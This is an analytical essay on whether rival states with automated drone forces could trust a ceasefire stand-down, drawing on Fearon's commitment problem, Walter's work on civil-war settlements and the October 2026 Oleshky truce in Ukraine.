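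The veto matters more than the hotline. If a counter-battery system fires back ten seconds after the first shell, the telephone call will be about an exchange of fire with casualties on both sides. People can settle an incident only if it stays small, so the injured side would have to hold or cap its return fire until notification is complete, which takes at least 15 minutes under the time limits in the table.

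Software could shorten that wait. When a headquarters detects a launch that nobody ordered, its network could immediately send the other side a signed message identifying the weapon as a stray, and the other side could hold return fire while an officer checks. A deliberate attacker could send the same message to gain a few minutes. The parties could limit this advantage by letting each message cover only one weapon, cancelling the protection if several arrive together, and always allowing the defences to shoot the weapon down.

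Even then, the message would help only if the owner's network had detected the launch. The owner gets no warning from a drone that has lost its link or a mine that somebody steps on, so the side that was hit has to make the first call, as Thailand did in January when it asked Cambodia what had happened.

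## Whether rivals would trust a stand-down

Even if officers clear up every stray shot by telephone, each government still has to decide whether to stand its force down. Its rival may have only stopped fighting and still be ready to attack. No government has yet made this choice with a fully automated force. Any conclusion about automated forces is therefore extrapolated from theory about ordinary wars and from cases in which people operated the weapons. The main recent case is a six-day truce around the Ukrainian town of Oleshky.

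### The commitment problem

Two governments can both prefer peace and still fail to keep it. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. But without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It arises even though each gunslinger knows exactly what the other wants. Expecting to meet again tomorrow does not solve it, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

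The danger grows with the advantage of attacking first. Let *p*₁ be side A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and *p*₂ its chance if B does. Let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be what a war would cost each side, as a share of what they are fighting over. Fearon shows that a peace neither side wants to break can exist only if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ < *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ

Suppose a war would do each side damage worth 15 per cent of the stakes. If A wins 60 per cent of the time when it attacks first and 40 per cent when B does, the difference is 20 points, less than the combined damage of 30, so some settlement will hold. If the figures are 70 and 30, the difference is 40 points and no settlement will hold. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has started many wars, because even in 1914 leaders did not reason that way. He thinks a first-strike advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

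A stand-down can create an advantage to striking first where none existed. If one army has packed its drones in crates and the other has not, the second army becomes more likely to win with a surprise attack.

Fearon also describes governments that attack because they expect a rival to grow stronger. They fear the peace terms they would then have to accept, and not necessarily a later attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a state that seems about to develop superintelligence. A truce in a drone war could raise the same fear on a smaller scale, because one side's factories or programmers may accomplish more during the pause than the other's.

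Civil wars show that rivals' willingness to settle depends heavily on whether they can keep their forces. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Barbara Walter, 1997) reports that negotiators settled 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Walter's explanation is that states can keep their armies after a settlement, so if one cheats, the other is no worse off than before and may even have used the pause to restock. The parties to a civil war have to disband or merge their forces, and each knows that the other could wait until it is defenceless and then attack.

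A ceasefire between two states with automated forces at first resembles the end of a war between states in Walter's account, where both sides can keep their armies. But the further each side stands down, the closer it comes to the position of a rebel army handing in its rifles.

### How much risk a government can accept

A simple condition shows when standing down is worth the risk. Let *B* be what a government gains by standing down if the rival complies, such as lower costs and fewer accidents. Let *L* be the extra loss if the rival attacks, compared with having stayed ready. If *q* is the chance that the rival cheats, standing down pays on average when (1 − *q*)*B* is greater than *qL*, which means

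*q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If *B* is 1 and *L* is 4, the chance of cheating has to be below 20 per cent. Halving *L* to 2 raises the limit to 33 per cent.

| Loss if the rival cheats, when the gain from compliance is 1 | Highest acceptable chance of cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

Walter observes that warring groups may reject a disarmament plan that is 95 per cent free of risk. The last row shows why this can be rational. A group should refuse a 5 per cent risk if it expects the loss to be more than 19 times the gain.

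Each government has to guess at *q* from the rival's past behaviour and its own intelligence, and two advisers may reasonably put it at 10 and 40 per cent. *L* is easier to change, because it depends on physical facts such as how many weapons are ready and how much warning a defender would get. Reducing *L* also tends to reduce *q*, since a rival has less reason to attack an opponent it cannot badly hurt. The condition treats a small loss that is certain and a huge one that is unlikely as equal if their averages match, but leaders who fear for their country's survival will want a much lower *q* than the table gives.

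### The Oleshky truce

Oleshky is on the Russian-held bank of the Dnipro, across from the city of Kherson. Its population had fallen from about 24,000 before the 2022 invasion to about 2,000, and some of those left were eating weeds and grass, according to Cook (2026), in *Ukraine says Russia used Melania Trump ceasefire to strengthen positions*. Russian sources cited by Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky*, said Ukrainian drones had largely driven Russian troops out of the town and out of land up to 30 kilometres behind the front.

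The US First Lady, Melania Trump, brokered a local truce in occupied Oleshky so that aid could get in and residents could leave. It lasted from 3 am Kyiv time on 27 October 2026 until late on 1 November, while both armies went on attacking each other elsewhere. On the first day the truce zone grew beyond the town to protect aid convoys, as Murdoch (2026) reported in *Oleshky ceasefire expands beyond occupied town as truce holds without reported violations*. Russian troops cleared mines from the roads until 29 October, and the aid convoy arrived the next day. Nearly 800 people left. Those bound for Ukrainian-held territory travelled through Crimea and southern Russia, flew to Belarus and crossed into Ukraine from there.

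People involved in organising the truce told the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda that they also wanted to find out whether commanders could carry out a political order to stop (Meduza, *If this works, it will be the first real ceasefire*, 2026). Ukrainian troops had asked several times for guarantees that "nothing bad would happen afterward" if they did. During the truce, the Institute for the Study of War warned that Russia might use it to rebuild its forces, according to Zoria's *Russia may use the Oleshky truce to rebuild its forces, ISW warns* (2026).

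ABC News' *Ceasefire in Russian-occupied Ukrainian city holds for first 30 hours, officials say* (2026) reported that the human rights commissioners of both countries, Dmytro Lubinets for Ukraine and Yana Lantratova for Russia, said there had been no violations in that time. But for 24 of those hours the parties had no agreed way to check an incident. Ukrainian negotiator David Arakhamia later told reporters that they had forgotten to set one up, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal. Each side meanwhile cited its own intelligence to claim that the other was moving ammunition. The negotiators then let each side keep two drones in the air, and Arakhamia insisted on seeing video before he took any complaint to the Russians. Officers from the two armies also spoke to each other directly.

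When the truce ended, Lantratova said there had been "no incidents or violations", according to The Moscow Times' *Oleshky Ceasefire and Aid Operation End Without Any Violations, Lantratova Says* (2026). Lubinets said on 2 November that neither side had reported any incidents or violations, including movements of heavy equipment. The Straits Times' *Longest truce of Ukraine war ends in Kherson* (2026) reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had refused to extend the truce.

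Ukraine's military gave a very different account within hours. Hodunova (2026) writes in *What Russia's military buildup during Oleshky ceasefire could mean for Kherson Oblast* that the agreement had banned large-scale movements of troops and equipment. The General Staff said that Russia had rotated its units, strengthened its positions and brought in ammunition. A Ukrainian marine brigade reported that 1,000 more Russian soldiers had arrived and moved 20 kilometres closer to the front. It also released drone footage of heavy equipment and supplies on the move, with red crosses on some of the vehicles.

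Oleksandr Prokudin, the Ukrainian governor of the Kherson region, said the Russians had restored almost everything Ukraine had spent about a year destroying. He said they brought in drones, artillery and ammunition, and searched the town's basements for places to hide drone operators.

Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, did not deny this. According to the Russian state outlet Vesti, he said one could assume with considerable confidence that Ukrainian forces had "also" used the time to regroup. He called this normal practice and referred further questions to the defence ministry. Altman reported that, as of 11 November, Russia had not officially commented on Prokudin's claims.

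The footage makes it likely that Russia moved troops and supplies, but no neutral party has established how much. Arakhamia thought the truth was probably "somewhere in the middle" and that any regrouping had been too small to harm Ukraine's position. As a negotiator, he had reason to defend the truce, while Prokudin had reason to stress the danger because his region was about to come under attack again. The two sides could also disagree about what "large-scale" meant in the agreement. The marines called Russian reconnaissance flights a violation too, but the negotiators had allowed each side two drones, so whether the flights broke the agreement depends on how many Russia flew and where.

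The two accounts are compatible if "violation" means shooting. Russia could have improved its position without firing, because Ukraine had kept Russian troops out of Oleshky with constant drone attacks. Once the drones stopped, the troops could drive back in. An automated force that controls ground only by firing at whoever enters it would lose that ground in any ceasefire that did not also ban movement. This loss is part of *L* even if the rival never launches a surprise attack.

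Ukraine seems to have expected this and gone ahead anyway. A spokesman for the marines said they had been betting that the Russians would bring in supplies. Kyiv could accept that risk because the truce covered one part of the front, and because people escaped from the town whether or not Russia cheated. Kyiv said Russia resumed its attacks on the Kherson region as soon as the truce ended (Euronews, *Russia resumes attacks on Ukraine's Kherson region after truce ends*, 2026). Yet on 6 November Ukrainian officials still hoped Oleshky could be a model for wider truces (Raufoglu, *Ukraine Hopes Oleshky Can Serve As Model For Wider Truce*).

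### Would automation make trust harder?

Automation gives a rival new reasons to distrust a stand-down, most obviously that waiting drones can take off within minutes of a command, leaving little warning. But the defender's sensors and interceptors can be ready just as quickly, so the danger depends on whether the attacker can resume fighting before the defender notices and prepares. If both sides keep their drones ready, neither has stood down, but neither gains much from restarting quickly.

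A rival cannot see a change in software, and inspectors have no dependable way to check for one. This matters less if the weapons are physically unable to attack. For example, a drone without a battery cannot fly, whatever software it runs.

A human army's stand-down is easier to believe because soldiers want to go home. In January 1919 thousands of British soldiers at Folkestone refused to board ships back to France. American troops in Manila and elsewhere demonstrated in January 1946 because the army was sending them home too slowly. A government that has let its soldiers return to their jobs and families would face strong political opposition if it called them back, and its rival would see the recall. Redeploying drones from a warehouse would not provoke that opposition.

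Stored drones go out of date as their batteries age and enemies learn to jam their radios, but a factory can quietly replace them. Drones differ less from professional armies, which do not go home after a war either. Even so, relying on an automated force removes one of the few signs of peaceful intent that a government cannot easily fake, which is sending soldiers home.

On the other hand, a rival might find a stand-down easier to trust if an automated force does exactly what its government orders. Every violation would then be the government's choice, and the rival could draw conclusions from it. A rival can learn less from a shot fired by a human soldier, who may have been drunk or frightened. Local commanders would also matter less in an automated force. The sources in Meduza's report thought a ceasefire was easier for Russia, with its rigid chain of command, than for Ukraine's decentralised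 army, where a well-known military blogger could stir up enough anger to wreck it.

No force obeys perfectly, and a malfunction does more damage to a rival's trust when the force has a better reputation for obedience. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival plans to resume the war. If the rival has a human army, there might be a shooting in 60 per cent of weeks when its government is sincere and in 90 per cent when it is not. A week with a shooting then raises the estimate only from 10 to 14 per cent. If the rival has an automated force, the figures might be 5 and 50 per cent, and a week with a shooting raises the estimate to 53 per cent. With *B* at 1 and *L* at 4, the government would stay stood down after a shooting by the human army but not after one by the automated force.

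A quiet front is also weaker evidence of peaceful intent when the forces are automated. In January 2022 American officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies towards Ukraine, and took this as a sign that it was preparing to invade. A drone force needs no blood supplies, and it has no soldiers whose cancelled leave or calls home could reveal a planned attack. It still needs fuel, batteries and trucks, but a government could hide much of their movement in ordinary traffic. A rival planning a surprise attack could therefore keep such a force silent until the attack began.

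Automation reduces doubt about whether a government can control its forces, but does little to reduce doubt about what it intends. Because the commitment problem is about intentions, rivals would probably, on balance, find a stand-down of automated forces harder to trust unless the parties made it physically slow to reverse.

### Making it slower to resume

A stand-down gives useful protection if the rival needs more time to resume fighting than the defender needs to notice and get ready. Suppose monitors take an hour to detect and confirm that the rival is preparing an attack, and the defender then needs six hours to recover its weapons. If the rival needs ten hours, the defender has three to spare, but if the rival needs only half an hour, it can attack before the monitors confirm anything, which makes monitoring almost useless.

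| Measure | Effect on a software-run force | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Strong against short-range drones and ground robots, weak against long-range drones, almost none against ballistic missiles | Forward positions, and ground it controls only by fire |
| Buffer zone | Slows and exposes an advance on the ground, but drones can fly over it | Land, and the use of it |
| Storage under third-party watch | Good, if the stores hold no launch-ready weapons | Secrecy about where its weapons are |
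| Removed batteries or warheads | Good, whatever the software does, until the owner refits the parts | Quick use of the same drones for defence |
| Staged, reciprocal steps | Limits the loss at each step | The option to stand down at once, and some control over timing |

Armistices have long included measures that make it hard to resume fighting, though not always for both sides. The 1918 armistice required Germany to surrender 5,000 guns, 25,000 machine guns and 1,700 aircraft and withdraw its army across the Rhine. This made it nearly impossible for Germany to resume the war, and left it with little protection if the Allies did. Germany signed because it expected to do worse by fighting on. Two governments that could both continue fighting will want terms that bind both of them.

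**Distance and buffer zones.** The best evidence comes from *Peace Time* (2004), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna's study of how long peace lasted after wars between states. She found that strong agreements markedly reduce the risk of another war, and that demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and commissions for settling disputes can all help.

As with monitoring, strong agreements may be linked to lasting peace only because governments that already want peace sign them. Fortna's statistics account for other things that affect the chance of renewed war, such as how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how strong each side is. Fortna also found that states usually put more effort into agreements where peace is hardest to keep, which would make strong agreements look less effective than they are in a simple comparison. But a government's private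 intentions are hard to measure, and the armies in these wars could not send thousands of cheap weapons by air across a demilitarised zone in a few minutes.

A fibre-optic drone with a 30-kilometre range could cross the 15-kilometre buffer zone that Kemp expects in Ukraine and reach another 15 kilometres beyond it. A zone wide enough to match its range would take up twice as much land, and longer-range drones could still cross it.

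A buffer zone would still be useful because aircraft cannot occupy a town, and soldiers or ground robots would have to cross open land in front of the monitors' cameras to do so. Around Oleshky, a zone that both armies had to stay out of might have kept the Russians from returning, but Ukraine would have had to trust the monitors to do what its drones had been doing. Russia would also have had to give up the right to station troops in a town it claims.

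Egypt and Israel combined several of these measures after the war of 1973. An agreement in January 1974 put United Nations troops between the two armies and limited each to 7,000 soldiers and 30 tanks in the area next to them. In 1975 Israel agreed to withdraw further, behind two mountain passes in the Sinai, and American civilians began running sensors there the following year. The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979. Their success owes a lot to geography, because tanks crossing the Sinai had to use a few routes that a small team could watch. Drones would be harder to monitor this way because they can take any route.

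A third party can guard stored weapons or only report when their owner opens the store. A report alone gives the defender some time if the weapons need hours of work before launch. Storage does little good if the container can also launch the weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from wooden cabins that trucks had carried close to the targets. Inspectors would therefore have to keep drones apart from their launchers and check that nobody could launch them from the storage building.

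Storage can also make a surprise attack more tempting. If one side has 20,000 drones and declares a warehouse holding 5,000 of them, its rival learns where they are and might destroy a quarter of the force with a few missiles. Spreading the drones over many small stores reduces this risk but requires more inspectors. Permanently stationing staff from a third country at each store would help more, because an attack would then kill that country's citizens.

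The great advantage of removing an essential part, such as a battery or warhead, is that the weapon can't work whatever its software does. India and Pakistan were long thought to store their nuclear warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which gave both some protection against a hasty launch. No army seems to have tried this with a large drone force, so the delay it would add can only be estimated by calculation.

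Suppose a country stores the batteries for 20,000 small drones 200 kilometres from the drones, and fitting each one takes two minutes. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would take four hours to deliver them, and 100 people would need nearly seven hours to fit them, so the whole force would be ready in almost eleven hours. If the country had to store the batteries uncharged, it would also need about 4,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to charge them, assuming a fifth of a kilowatt-hour each. Machines that swap batteries could cut the time sharply, and the country could attack sooner by using the first few thousand drones instead of waiting for the rest.

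Batteries are also ordinary commercial goods, so a government could buy a second set, and long-range drones usually burn petrol anyway. The parties should instead remove whatever is hardest to replace, which might be the guidance computer of a long-range drone or the warhead of a ballistic missile. But neither side would agree to disable the drones it uses for defence. Ukraine, for example, shoots down Russian long-range drones with small interceptor drones that resemble attack drones. Exempting interceptors would leave each side with thousands of drones that it could adapt for attack, so the agreement would have to limit their number and where they may be.

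Governments can stand down part of their forces at a time, each waiting for the other to match the last step. Dividing the process into ten equal steps would not by itself change the acceptable risk. If each step brought a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the possible loss, the limit would still be 20 per cent.

Standing down in stages helps because a force can put away the weapons it needs least first, so the possible loss grows faster than the share stood down. Suppose that standing down a share *s* of the force brings a benefit of *s* if the rival complies and a loss of 4*s*² if it cheats. The highest acceptable chance of cheating is then 1/(1 + 4*s*), which is 50 per cent for a quarter of the force, 33 per cent for half and 20 per cent for all of it. A government that put the chance at 30 per cent could expect to gain from standing down half its force but not all of it.

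Each step also lets the two sides see whether the other keeps its word, but a rival that plans to cheat has good reason to comply at first. Walter argues that in civil wars, even a party that disarms gradually and in return for matching steps will eventually be unable to defend itself, and its enemy need only wait for that moment. Both sides must also start together, because a side that stops first can be left exposed, as the Austro-Hungarian army was in 1918. Each step should therefore be small enough that a side can reverse it within hours if its rival fails to match it.

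Walter thinks only an outside power can solve the problem in civil wars, by guaranteeing the safety of both sides while they disarm. The guarantor needs its own interest in keeping the peace, enough force to punish whoever cheats, and a visible way to show that it will act, such as stationing troops at the weapons stores. Observers who can only report do not meet these conditions. In May 1967 Egypt asked the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers from the Sinai, the UN did so, and war broke out less than three weeks later.

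Few states could guarantee a stand-down between two large automated forces. The guarantor would have to detect a renewed attack and respond before it succeeded, so it would probably need its own automated forces nearby. The United States has the means to do this for Russia and Ukraine, but its commitment is in doubt. In the week of the Oleshky truce, Zelensky described late deliveries of Patriot missiles as part of a trend of American disengagement, ABC News reported.

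Unlike the rebels Walter describes, two rival states can stand down only part of their forces. Each can keep enough interceptors and ready weapons to survive a surprise attack, and store or disable the rest. Both would still pay for large forces, but neither would have to trust the other very much.
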